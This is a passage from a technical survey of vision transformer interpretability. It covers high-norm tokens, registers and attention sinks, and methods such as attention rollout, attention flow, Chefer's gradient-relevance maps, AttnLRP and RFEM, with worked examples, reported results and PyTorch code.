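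The OpenCLIP result probably arose because LOST used that model's value vectors, whereas it used keys for DINOv2. Even without registers, the spots were visible in OpenCLIP's keys and queries but not in its values. The value projection apparently maps whatever makes these tokens long to almost nothing, so LOST had little to gain from removing them.

### Other models, and spots without high norms

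Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the experiments on more models and found that size is a poor predictor of high-norm tokens. The small DeiT-III and base OpenCLIP models had them, and the norms were larger in the base OpenCLIP model than in the huge one. DINO and the small and base DINOv2 models had clean feature maps.

They also distinguished high-norm tokens from attention artifacts, which the original paper had treated as the same thing. A high-norm token is a long vector at the model's output, while an attention artifact is a patch with a disproportionate weight in the CLS row. The two coincide in DINOv2's giant model, but in DINOv2-L a patch could dominate the attention map without standing out in the feature map.

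Part of this mismatch may come from where they measured the norm. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that the largest patch norm in DINOv2-L drops in the last layer, which makes the outliers hard to pick out at the output. The last layer computes its attention from the tokens that enter it, so a patch could have a large norm there and an ordinary one at the output. Neither paper tested this explanation directly.

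High norm and high attention can also occur in different tokens for a simpler reason. Layer normalisation rescales every token before the model computes its key, so the attention a token receives depends on the direction of its vector rather than its length.

The probing results varied between model families. In the table, "high-norm" means the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model.

| Model | Position accuracy, ordinary / high-norm | ImageNet accuracy, ordinary / high-norm |
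|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5% / 7.6% | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1% / 19.2% | 55.6% / 57.0% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% / 8.2% | 59.2% / 69.5% |
| DeiT-III-M | 7.5% / 7.1% | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| Swin-S | 19.4% / 13.4% | 74.1% / 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% / 100% | 69.3% / 63.5% |

The finding that high-norm tokens carry global information held up in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, but the loss of position information was clear only in the DINOv2 models. PVT's perfect score on position prediction is odd, though it would make sense if its high-norm tokens always occupied the same few places. Labeling the top 2% of tokens as "high-norm" guarantees that every model has some, including DINOv2-S, which has no separate group of them. A histogram of token norms with two peaks is better evidence of a separate group than a percentile cutoff.

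### Moving the spots without retraining

Most published models have no registers, and retraining them takes a lot of compute. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* describes a way to add a register to a model that is already trained. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the high norms appear right after the MLP of layer 6, and strong CLS attention to the same patches follows. Fewer than ten of the 3,072 neurons in that MLP's hidden layer are consistently very active on those patches. The method finds these "register neurons" and redirects their activity to the added register.

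1. Run a set of images through the model and mark every patch whose norm exceeds a threshold, 75 for OpenCLIP and 150 for DINOv2-L.
2. For each MLP neuron up to the layers where the high norms arise, average its activation over the marked patches. Keep the neurons with the highest averages, 10 in OpenCLIP and 45 in DINOv2-L.
3. Append one extra token to the input, filled with zeros.
4. During the forward pass, find each register neuron's highest activation over all tokens. Write that number into the extra token and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.

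An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to a token, scaled by the neuron's activation. In OpenCLIP, the vectors of the register neurons have large entries in the same few dimensions, so moving their activations to another token moves the high norm there too. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons did not create a high-norm token, even when the researchers gave them the register neurons' activation values.

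The same edit can put the spots on any patch, even arranging them in the shape of a heart, so the position of a bright patch need not have much to do with the object. Moving the spots onto written words that were misleading CLIP about an image's content also reduced the share of images in which the words misled the model from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as low as masking the words' pixels did. A patch that becomes a high-norm token therefore loses much of its own content.

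Switching the neurons off lowered OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, while moving their activations to an extra token left it unchanged. The model needs a high-norm token, but that token doesn't have to be at a particular patch.

| Measure | DINOv2-L | With test-time register | Trained with registers | OpenCLIP | With test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, linear classifier | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
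| ADE20k, pixel labelling | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 40.2 | 40.3 |
| Masks from CLS attention, IoU | 38.3 | 38.9 | 33.9 | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Masks from CLS attention, pixel accuracy | 87.6 | 87.6 | 91.4 | 76.0 | 74.2 |
| LOST on VOC07 | 32.2 | 53.8 | 56.2 | 30.8 | 30.9 |

The maps look much cleaner in both models, but their scores improve on different measures. DINOv2 gained 21.6 points on LOST and almost nothing on attention masks, while OpenCLIP gained 5.3 points on mask IoU and nothing on LOST. A cleaner map does not necessarily fit the object better, since the DINOv2 model trained with registers had clean maps but the lowest mask IoU of the three DINOv2 versions.

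### Attention sinks with small and large values

A patch that draws attention from most queries is an attention sink, whatever its norm. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies and reports sinks in language models, vision transformers and models that combine the two.

The survey's detection rule flags any token whose column in the attention matrix adds up to more than τ times the average column total. The survey mentions τ = 1,000, which suits long texts, but a typical ViT needs a much lower threshold because none of its tokens could ever exceed that one. Each row sums to 1, so the average column total is also 1, and no column total can exceed the number of tokens, which is 257 for a 16×16 grid with CLS.

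Column totals measure how much attention a patch receives, but not what effect that attention has. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that sinks that look the same can do two different jobs, which the value vectors help to distinguish.

The first is the "no-op" that Bondarenko and colleagues described, in which a head does nothing by putting its weight on a token with a tiny value. Fesser and colleagues prove that a strong sink of this kind must have a small value. If each query puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on the sink, and the head's output for each is no longer than δ, then

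‖v_sink‖ ≤ (δ + ε V_max) / (1 − ε)

where V_max is the length of the longest value. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and V_max = 1, the sink's value can be no longer than 0.17.

The sink's second function is to broadcast nearly the same vector to every token that attends to it. In this case, its value has ordinary length. If that value is (3, 4) and two queries give the sink weights of 0.9 and 0.8, it adds (2.7, 3.6) to one and (2.4, 3.2) to the other. These vectors point in the same direction, so the matrix of updates has a rank close to 1. Fesser and colleagues measure this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Singular values of 10, 2 and 1 give a stable rank of 105/100 = 1.05.

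In DINOv2's giant model, the sinks formed two groups. Most of those in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while those in deeper layers had ordinary value vectors and updates of rank close to 1. CLS was the main sink in early layers and patches were in later ones, which helps explain why the spots appear mainly in maps of later layers. In DINOv2-L, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never had one.

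Fesser and colleagues then changed the sinks' values in pretrained models and measured the effect on the final patch tokens.

| Change | Sink with a small value | Sink that broadcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Set its value to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Use the sink value from another image | Little effect | Much smaller effect than an ordinary value |
| Use the value of an ordinary token | Large effect | Large effect |
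| Remove attention to it | Large effect | Large effect |

Removing attention to a sink with a small value does harm because the weight has to go to other tokens, whose values are not small. For a broadcasting sink, the model depended on having a vector there, but the second row shows that, surprisingly, a vector from a different image provided most of the benefit. In the tested heads, the broadcast was largely the same for every image.

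The sink counts come from four versions of a ViT-L trained on ImageNet with LeJEPA, a self-supervised method. A head in a layer counted as having a sink if at least 90% of queries put at least half their attention weight on the same token. The sink was classed as do-nothing if the length of that token's value vector was at most 0.2 times the average for the head's other values, and as broadcasting if it was at least 0.5 times that average.

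| Sinks per image | Do-nothing | Broadcasting | All | On CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| With gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 2.02 |
| With global pathway | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| With both | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

A gate lets the model scale down a head's output, so the head no longer needs to attend to a token with a tiny value vector. With the gate, the do-nothing sinks vanished, but broadcasting sinks became about 40 times as common. The global pathway sends a shared vector to all tokens without using attention, and a training penalty discourages the use of attention for the same purpose. This combination removed most of the extra sinks.

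These counts depend heavily on the rule. The standard model's do-nothing count fell from 0.25 to 0.02 when the rule required every query, rather than 90% of queries, to put half its weight on the sink. The counts are low relative to the 368 combinations of layer and head, and they describe only these four models. DINOv2 has heads with a sink in most images.

### Whether a cleaner map is a truer one

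Registers take most of the sink attention away from patches, but the sinks remain. In DINOv2's giant model with registers, Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink on the registers, mostly with small values. A standard attention map omits the register columns, so the background looks clean even though the model still relies on sinks.

Lappe and Giese tested what such a map leaves out. They made the last layer's CLS token attend only to the patches or only to the registers by setting its attention to the other group to zero. They then used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare each result with the full attention output. CKA is 1 when two sets of vectors show the same pattern of similarities among the same images.

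In the small and base models, the patches alone reproduced the full output almost perfectly. In the large and giant models they reproduced it poorly, and in the giant model the registers alone came closer to it than the patches did. A classifier trained on the full output also did badly in the two larger models when it received only the patches' part. So for small models with registers, the patch map covers nearly everything that attention adds to CLS in the last layer, but for the giant model it covers the less important part.

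In the giant model, the longest register was almost identical from image to image just before the last layer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989. Lappe and Giese showed that a few very large entries account for this similarity. Layer normalisation shrinks those entries, and the key and value projections can filter them out and pass on the smaller ones, which may differ between images.

Setting a register's contribution to zero removes both the vector that later computation relies on and any information specific to the image. An experiment that only zeroes registers can therefore overstate how much the model depends on that information. In experiments by Fesser and colleagues, zeroing a broadcasting sink had a large effect, while swapping in the value from another image had a much smaller one.

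The objection weakens the classification result more than the CKA result. A classifier trained on full outputs may fail just because a constant part is missing. CKA first subtracts the average over images, which removes any contribution that is the same for every image. The registers' contribution in the giant model must therefore vary between images. It could vary because the registers' content varies, or because CLS attends to them more in some images than in others. Lappe and Giese found that the share of CLS attention going to registers differs widely between images. Exchanging register values between images would separate the two possibilities.

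There are other ways to avoid the bright patches besides registers. Even without registers, the CLS state of DINOv2's giant model is nearly final before the last layer, so cleaning that layer's attention map cannot restore information that reached CLS earlier.

### Sinks in vision-language models

In a vision-language model, sinks can arise in the image encoder or in the language model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* found encoder sinks in LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, where the encoder's high-norm patches also showed up as bright spots in the language model's attention to the image. Adding a test-time register to the encoder cleaned those maps and left the average score on eight benchmarks unchanged at 46.2.

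Zhang and colleagues found mostly the second kind. They defined a sink as an image token that receives at least 100 times its equal share of the attention to the image and lies outside the object in question. By their measure, seven of ten models had substantial sinks. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same image encoder with different language models, but sinks received 2% of the image attention in the first and 24% in the second. LLaVA was not among the ten models, so both findings can be right.

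Zhang and colleagues edited keys to show that an image token becomes a sink because its key resembles that of the text sink, the language model's own sink. When they removed the text sink's direction from the image sinks' keys, those sinks' share of the image attention fell to zero. Eight random image tokens given the text sink's key took 91% to 97% of the image attention, compared with at most 9% when given a random key of the same length. When the researchers removed the image sinks throughout the model, most of the freed attention went to the text sink and none went to the queried object. The object became the brightest spot on many maps only because the brighter sinks were gone.

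Gemma-4 is different because most of its layers attend only within a limited window, and the question is often too far from the text sink to attend to it. Some image tokens then act as sinks instead. Shrinking the image so that the whole prompt fitted in the window moved a third to a half of the question's attention in these layers back to the text.

The cleaned maps were better for locating objects. In the cropping method, Qwen3-VL-8B's crops missed the queried object 78% of the time with the raw map and 10% with the cleaned one. Across the 28 comparisons that included both kinds of map, accuracy rose by 2.9 points with raw maps and 4.1 with cleaned ones. But the keys were edited in a separate pass, and the model still used the original keys when it wrote the answer, so the raw map is the accurate record of the attention weights behind that answer.

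### Diagnosing a bright patch

A bright patch on the background could be a sink, a high-norm token, both, or a region that matters to the prediction. Three measurements help tell these apart: the norm of each token as it enters the layer, the attention it receives from all queries, and the length of its value vector. The code below computes them for the last layer of DINOv2-L in timm.

```python
import timm, torch

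model = timm.create_model("vit_large_patch14_dinov2", pretrained=True).eval()
block = model.blocks[-1]
attn = block.attn
attn.fused_attn = False
s = {}
handles = [
    block.register_forward_pre_hook(lambda m, args: s.update(z=args[0])),
    attn.qkv.register_forward_hook(lambda m, args, out: s.update(qkv=out)),
    attn.attn_drop.register_forward_hook(lambda m, args, out: s.update(A=out))]
with torch.no_grad():
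    model(x)                                  # x: one normalised image
for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()

A = s["A"][0]                                 # (heads, tokens, tokens)
H, N = A.shape[:2]
norm = s["z"][0].norm(dim=-1)                 # (tokens,)
received = A.sum(dim=1)                       # (heads, tokens), 1 = equal share
v = s["qkv"].reshape(1, N, 3, H, attn.head_dim)[0, :, 2]
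length = v.norm(dim=-1).T                     # (heads, tokens)
ratio = length * (N - 1) / (length.sum(-1, keepdim=True) - length)

p = model.num_prefix_tokens
h = received[:, p:].max(dim=1).values.argmax()    # head with the strongest patch sink
grid = model.patch_embed.grid_size
panels = [t[p:].reshape(grid) for t in (A[h, 0], norm, received[h], ratio[h])]
```

The four panels show the head's CLS map, the norms, the attention received and the relative value lengths. The code uses one head because a token may have a tiny value in one head and an ordinary value in another, so averaging across heads can hide the pattern. It takes the norm at the layer's input because the outliers in DINOv2-L are hard to see at the output.

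| Norm | Attention received | Value length | Likely reading of a patch that is bright in the CLS map |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Below about 0.2 | Do-nothing sink; the patch adds little to the head's output |
| High | High | Above about 0.5 | Possible broadcast; check the stable rank of the head's output |
| Ordinary | High | Below about 0.2 | Do-nothing sink without a high norm |
| High | Ordinary | Any | Mainly CLS attends to it, but its token may describe the whole image instead of the patch |
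| Ordinary | Ordinary | Above about 0.5 | Not a sink; the patch may matter to the prediction |

The cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.5 come from Fesser and colleagues' LeJEPA models, so they are only a starting point for other models. For norms, it is better to plot a histogram over a few hundred images and look for a separate group. Averaging the norm panel over the same images also shows spots that depend on position, such as DINOv2's stripes.

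The panels omit the prefix tokens, so the same quantities for those tokens need to be printed as numbers. In a model with registers, `received[h, :p]` and `ratio[h, :p]` show whether a map looks clean only because its sinks have moved to the prefix tokens.

If a patch looks like a broadcasting sink, the next step is to replace its value vector with one from a sink in another image and run the rest of the model. If the prediction barely changes, it did not depend on anything specific to this image at that patch. Zeroing the value vector in a separate run shows how much the model depends on having some vector there.

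In the language part of a vision-language model, norms and value lengths identify sinks less reliably. Zhang and colleagues scored each measurement by how often it ranks a sink above another image token, so guessing would score 50%. Across the seven models with substantial sinks, the token's norm averaged 80% but scored 25% at worst, and small value length averaged 72% but scored 8% at worst. The cosine between an image token's key and the text sink's key, after subtracting the average image key from both, never scored below 99%.

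## Combining layers, heads and gradients into one map

Each layer mixes information between tokens, so a bright cell in a last-layer attention map can reflect information from elsewhere in the image. Methods that combine layers try to trace the attention weights back to the original patches. Later methods also use the gradient of a class score, which makes the map depend on the chosen class.

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) found that attention weights in deeper layers can be a poor guide to which input words affect a model's prediction. They trained a small six-layer text model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They then replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. The average rank correlation between these changes and the CLS token's attention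 weights was 0.69 in the first layer, close to zero in layers 2 to 4, and 0.29 in the last layer.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's first remedy, attention rollout, treats each layer as a weighted average of the tokens that enter it. Suppose a layer simply adds AZ to the token states Z, where A is the attention matrix averaged over heads. The new states are (A + I)Z, and the identity matrix I stands for the residual connection. The rows of A + I sum to 2, so halving them restores an average:

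Â = ½A + ½I

Rollout multiplies these matrices for all L layers, with the last layer on the left:

R = Â_L Â_{L−1} ⋯ Â_1

Entry R_ij is the sum of the weights of all paths from token i after the last layer back to input token j. A path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

Two layers and three tokens (CLS and the patches a and b) are enough to see the effect.

| Row | A | Â |
|---|---|---|
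| Layer 1, CLS | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Layer 1, a | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.05, 0.55, 0.4) |
| Layer 1, b | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) |
| Layer 2, CLS | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.35, 0.05) |

The CLS row of R is the average of the layer 1 rows, weighted by the CLS row of layer 2:

0.6 × (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.35 × (0.05, 0.55, 0.4) + 0.05 × (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) = (0.3825, 0.3775, 0.24)

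In the last layer alone, CLS gives b 0.1 of the 0.8 it gives to patches, or 12.5%. After rollout, b has 0.24 of 0.6175, or about 39%. The increase comes mostly through patch a, whose token attended strongly to b in layer 1 before CLS attended to a in layer 2. That path supplies 0.14 of b's 0.24.

The remaining 0.3825 goes back to the CLS token's starting vector, and a rollout map leaves this share out.

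A CLS map needs only one row of R. The code below starts with all the weight on CLS and works backwards through the layers, which avoids multiplying full matrices.

```python
def trace_cls(layers, keep):
    # layers: one (tokens, tokens) matrix per layer, first layer first
    row = layers[0].new_zeros(layers[0].shape[-1])
    row[0] = 1
    for M in reversed(layers):
        row = keep * row + row @ M
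    return row

# attentions: one (1, heads, tokens, tokens) tensor per layer
rollout = trace_cls([0.5 * A[0].mean(dim=0) for A in attentions], keep=0.5)
```

Without `reversed`, the code multiplies the matrices in the wrong order. It raises no error and the result still sums to 1, so the three-token example is a useful test.

### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. An input token's score is the largest flow the pipes can carry between it and the final CLS token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe split its capacity.

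In the example, the route from CLS to b through a has capacities of 0.35 and 0.4, so it carries 0.35. The routes through CLS and b carry 0.1 and 0.05, which gives b a score of 0.5. Patch a scores 0.7 by the same method. The method computes each score separately, so the scores don't have to sum to 1. Patch b gets about 42% of the patch total, a little more than with rollout.

Flow tends to spread the scores over the most-attended tokens, while rollout concentrates them more. On the verb task, both did much better than the last layer's raw attention.

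| Rank correlation in the last layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb model, effect of replacing each word | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb model, input gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT on film reviews, input gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The third row comes from a larger pretrained language model, where neither method agreed with the gradients to any useful degree. None of these experiments used images.

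Flow also takes far more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema say the number of operations grows as d·n² for rollout and d²·n⁴ for flow, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. For ViT-B/16, with 12 layers and 197 tokens, that is about 470,000 for rollout and 217 billion for flow. The flow figure is a worst-case bound, but it helps explain why rollout became the usual choice for images.

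### What rollout assumes

The factor of ½ gives a token's previous state and the attention update equal weight, but in a real model their balance depends on the lengths and directions of the vectors and varies by layer and token. Changing the residual weight in the example changes which patch ranks first.

| Weight on the residual connection | Rollout weight of a | Rollout weight of b | b's share of the patch total |
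|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.210 | 0.660 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 0.376 | 0.386 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.240 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 0.216 | 0.074 | 26% |

Averaging the heads assumes that every head uses the output of every earlier head equally. Suppose one head in layer 1 copies information from b into a's token, but the heads in layer 2 don't read from the directions that head writes to. The information never reaches CLS, yet rollout still counts the path.

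Rollout also leaves out the values and the MLPs. If the value vector of a's token in layer 2 were zero, nothing would reach CLS through it, yet the rollout map would stay the same. Rollout likewise counts the full weight that attention sinks receive in each layer, even when their value vectors are tiny.

Rollout uses nothing from the classifier, so it gives the same map for every class. All its weights are positive, so it cannot distinguish a patch that supports a class from one that counts against it.

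### Why repeated products make the rows alike

Each row of a rollout product is an average of the rows of the product below it. Averages differ less than the things averaged, so the rows tend to converge as layers accumulate. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measure the remaining difference with the Dobrushin coefficient:

κ(P) = ½ max over i, k of Σ_j |P_ij − P_kj|

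The coefficient is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when two rows put their weight on entirely different tokens. The coefficient of a product of matrices is at most the product of their coefficients. If every layer had the Â of layer 1 in the example, the rows of the product would converge quickly.

| Number of layers | CLS row | Row of b | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) | (0.100, 0.100, 0.800) | 0.70 |
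| 2 | (0.385, 0.355, 0.260) | (0.145, 0.165, 0.690) | 0.43 |
| 4 | (0.221, 0.306, 0.473) | (0.172, 0.224, 0.604) | 0.13 |
| 8 | (0.176, 0.251, 0.573) | (0.176, 0.245, 0.580) | 0.01 |

After eight layers, the maps for CLS and b would look the same. A ninth layer would hardly change the CLS row, whatever its CLS weights were, because it would only average nearly identical rows. Rollout can therefore lose the information in the last layer's CLS row, which feeds the classifier.

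Identical rows need not be uniform. In the table, b has the largest weight in every row. If most queries attend to the same sink in many layers, all the rows can end up concentrated on that sink.

Biccari and colleagues found strong convergence in trained models. The coefficient was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, roughly halving with each additional layer, while prediction accuracy hardly changed. This halving would occur if all queries in a layer had the same attention weights, since only the identity matrix would then keep the rows different.

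Biccari and colleagues studied transformers that estimate a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, with one token per variable, not vision models. They point out that their bound does not by itself prove that the coefficient falls with depth. They also averaged the rollout matrices over the test set, which can lower the coefficient relative to the average for single inputs but cannot raise it. A ViT whose heads attend to different places for different queries could keep the rows of its rollout matrix distinct through more layers. κ takes one line of code to compute from a full rollout matrix, so it is easy to check before relying on a map.

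### What a gradient adds

The gradient of a class score with respect to an attention weight measures how fast the score would change if that weight rose. By the formula GVᵀ given earlier, the gradient for entry (i, j) is g_i · v_j, where g_i is the gradient of the score with respect to the head's output for token i, and v_j is the value vector of token j. The gradient therefore reflects the value vectors and, through g_i, the effect of later layers to a first approximation.

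The three-token head from the first section has weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and values of (0.1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the gradient of the class score with respect to the head's output is (1, −2).

| Token | Weight | Gradient of the weight | Weight × gradient | Positive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 3 | 0.090 | −2 | −0.180 | 0 |

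The token with the most attention now contributes little, and the one with the least counts strongly against the class. For another class, the output gradient might be (−1, 2), which would reverse every sign. The products in the fourth column sum to about 0.13, the dot product of the head's output and its gradient. Discarding the negative products hides the third token, and the sum no longer equals that dot product.

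### Chefer's method

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) combined gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with a quantity at the output, called relevance, and passes it backwards through the network. At each step, it divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The method conserves relevance if these shares always add up to the unit's relevance.

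Residual connections make this division unstable. If a layer adds 100 and −99 to get 1, a relevance of 1 splits into 100 and −99. These still sum to 1, but each is far larger than the relevance being split, and later steps can enlarge them further. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two totals by their absolute sizes, which gives 100/199 = 0.503 and 99/199 = 0.497. They apply the same correction to matrix products, where the basic rule does not conserve relevance.

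The propagation starts with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. It gives each attention weight a relevance R, which the method combines with the gradient ∇A of the class score:

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

C = Ā_L Ā_{L−1} ⋯ Ā_1

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and ⁺ means replacing negative numbers with zero. The map is the CLS row of C, without the entries for the prefix tokens. The paper numbers the blocks from the output, so its formula for C begins with block 1. Anyone who numbers blocks from the input has to reverse the order.

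The relevance R sums to 1 at every layer, but the finished map does not preserve this total, because the method then multiplies R by the gradient and discards negative products. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes the weighted quantity as an approximate mean squared relevance. If R were simply A ⊙ ∇A, for example, multiplying by ∇A again would square the gradient, and strong evidence against a class would look like strong evidence for it. Chefer's rules for R differ from this simple case, but the map's values are still best read as a ranking rather than as shares of the class score.

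Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on ViT-Base by masking pixels in order of relevance and measuring accuracy as they went. They also compared the maps with object outlines.

| Map | Accuracy, most relevant pixels masked first (lower is better) | Accuracy, least relevant masked first (higher is better) | Overlap with objects (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
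| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| Chefer's method, last layer only | 18.0 | 52.4 | 59.9 |
| Chefer's method, attention weights in place of gradients | 18.2 | 52.9 | 59.9 |
| Chefer's method, complete | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0 |

Using only the last layer, the method beat rollout over all layers on two of the three measures. Multiplying the layers together added only one or two points. Most of the improvement over raw attention came from including relevance and gradients, so token mixing was probably not the main weakness of the last-layer map in this model.

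Achtibat and colleagues report that later work by Chefer's group dropped the relevance step and used the positive part of A ⊙ ∇A, which improved faithfulness in cross-attention layers. That version takes only a few lines of code with Hugging Face's eager attention and the function above.

```python
outputs = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True)    # no torch.no_grad() here
score = outputs.logits[0, class_index]
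grads = torch.autograd.grad(score, outputs.attentions)

layers = [(A[0].detach() * G[0]).clamp(min=0).mean(dim=0)
          for A, G in zip(outputs.attentions, grads)]
class_map = trace_cls(layers, keep=1)[1:]            # drops CLS
```

The gradient must come from the class score before the final softmax, because a class's probability after the softmax also depends on the scores of all the other classes, and its gradient nearly vanishes when the model is very confident.

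### AttnLRP

AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, propagates relevance all the way back to the pixels. It starts with the class score itself, so the relevance values of all inputs would ideally add up to that score. The rules below omit a small constant that prevents division by zero.

| Operation | How relevance moves backwards |
|---|---|
| Linear layer, z_j = Σ_i w_ji x_i | R(x_i) = Σ_j (w_ji x_i / z_j) R(z_j) |
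| Product O = AV, half to the weights | R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip R(O_jp) / (2 O_jp) |
| Product O = AV, half to the values | R(V_ip) = Σ_j A_ji V_ip R(O_jp) / (2 O_jp) |
| Softmax, s = softmax(x) | R(x_i) = x_i (R(s_i) − s_i Σ_j R(s_j)) |
| Layer normalisation and activation functions | Relevance passes through unchanged |

The product QKᵀ follows the same half-and-half rule. Normalisation needs its own rule because it nearly cancels any change in the length of its input vector, so a simple linear approximation would lose about 99% of the relevance there.

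If the relevance of each output entry in the three-token head is the entry times its gradient, the total is again 0.131. The values of the three tokens receive 0.033, 0.122 and −0.090, and so do their attention weights. The softmax rule then converts the relevance of the attention weights into −0.021, 0.106 and 0 for the scores, which were 2, 1 and 0. This rule does not conserve the total, since a relevance of 0.066 entered the softmax step and 0.086 left it. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that softmax returns 1/N for each of N tokens even when every score is zero. They assign the difference to that constant part.

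*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that the softmax rule is the score multiplied by its ordinary gradient. An implementation can therefore leave linear and softmax layers unchanged, modify the backward pass of the products, normalisations and activations, and multiply the resulting gradient by the input.

An older alternative, usually called CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants, so all of a head's relevance goes to the values and none to the queries or keys. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposed this rule, along with a constant scale for layer normalisation. In the example, the tokens receive 0.067, 0.245 and −0.180, the same numbers that weight times gradient gives.

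For ViTs, Achtibat and colleagues also replace the basic rule for linear layers with the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to an output of 1, the basic rule gives them relevances of 3 and −2. With γ = 0.25, the positive contribution counts as 3.75, and the relevances become 2.14 and −1.14. This reduces the large opposing values that make pixel maps noisy.

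One test on ViT-B/16 with ImageNet measured the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant parts of the image first and one for removing the most relevant parts first. A larger area indicates a better map.

| Method | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Rollout | 1.31 |
| CP-LRP, basic rule | 2.53 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 |

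The γ-rule accounts for nearly all of the gain over older methods. Passing relevance through the attention weights as well added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues say γ needs tuning for each ViT, so a poor AttnLRP map may come from a poor choice of γ.

A rule that conserves the total can still divide it in different ways. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the product is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, the half-and-half rule assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the three factors. If it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4), the rule assigns 12, 6 and 6. Both sets add up to 24, but the explanation depends on where the programmer put the brackets. Setting any one factor to zero removes the whole 24 in either case.

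You et al. tested how closely AttnLRP and CP-LRP scores on BERT matched the effect of removing one word at a time. CP-LRP matched it better, mainly because of the middle and late layers, but AttnLRP does better on tests that remove many words in sequence. The choice between them depends on which kind of removal matters to the user. These results come from text, not images.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues point out in *Revisiting LRP* (2025) that existing LRP methods for transformers overlook positional encoding, and that this omission breaks conservation of relevance. In a plain ViT, which adds position vectors at the start of the network, a map that covers only pixels leaves out the relevance that belongs to those vectors.

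### Filtering heads before combining them

Averaging across heads can hide one informative head among eleven flat ones. RFEM, the method Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) propose in *There is More to Attention*, keeps the heads separate until the end. It works in four steps.

1. For each head number h, add the identity to head h's attention matrix in every layer and multiply the results across layers.
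2. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the product's entries.
3. Set entries of at least μ + Kσ to 1 and all others to 0, where K is a setting chosen by the user.
4. Add up the filtered matrices, each weighted by the largest entry of its unfiltered product, and draw the CLS row.

A class-specific version multiplies each attention matrix by its gradient before the first step.

The first step relies on the numbering of the heads, which is arbitrary. Head 3 in layer 5 takes its input from the whole residual stream, so it has no special connection with head 3 in layer 4. Renumbering the heads of one layer, together with their weights, leaves the model's predictions unchanged but can change the RFEM map. Ordinary rollout avoids this problem because it averages the heads, so their order doesn't matter.

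Ayyar and colleagues compared the maps with human gaze on 284 photographs of Mexican buildings. The viewers had to identify the architectural style, which is close to the model's task. The table shows the correlation with gaze and the area under the deletion curve.

| Method | Correlation with gaze (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.410 | 0.345 |
| RFEM | 0.450 | 0.323 |
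| Chefer's method | 0.447 | 0.325 |
| AttnLRP | 0.417 | 0.315 |
| Attention × gradient, then rollout | 0.458 | 0.296 |
| RFEM, class-specific | 0.489 | 0.282 |

Filtering improved on rollout by both measures, and gradients helped further. The differences are small compared with the variation between images, since the gaze correlations have standard deviations of about 0.17. AttnLRP beat RFEM on deletion but agreed less with gaze, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

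### BiCAM and evidence against a class

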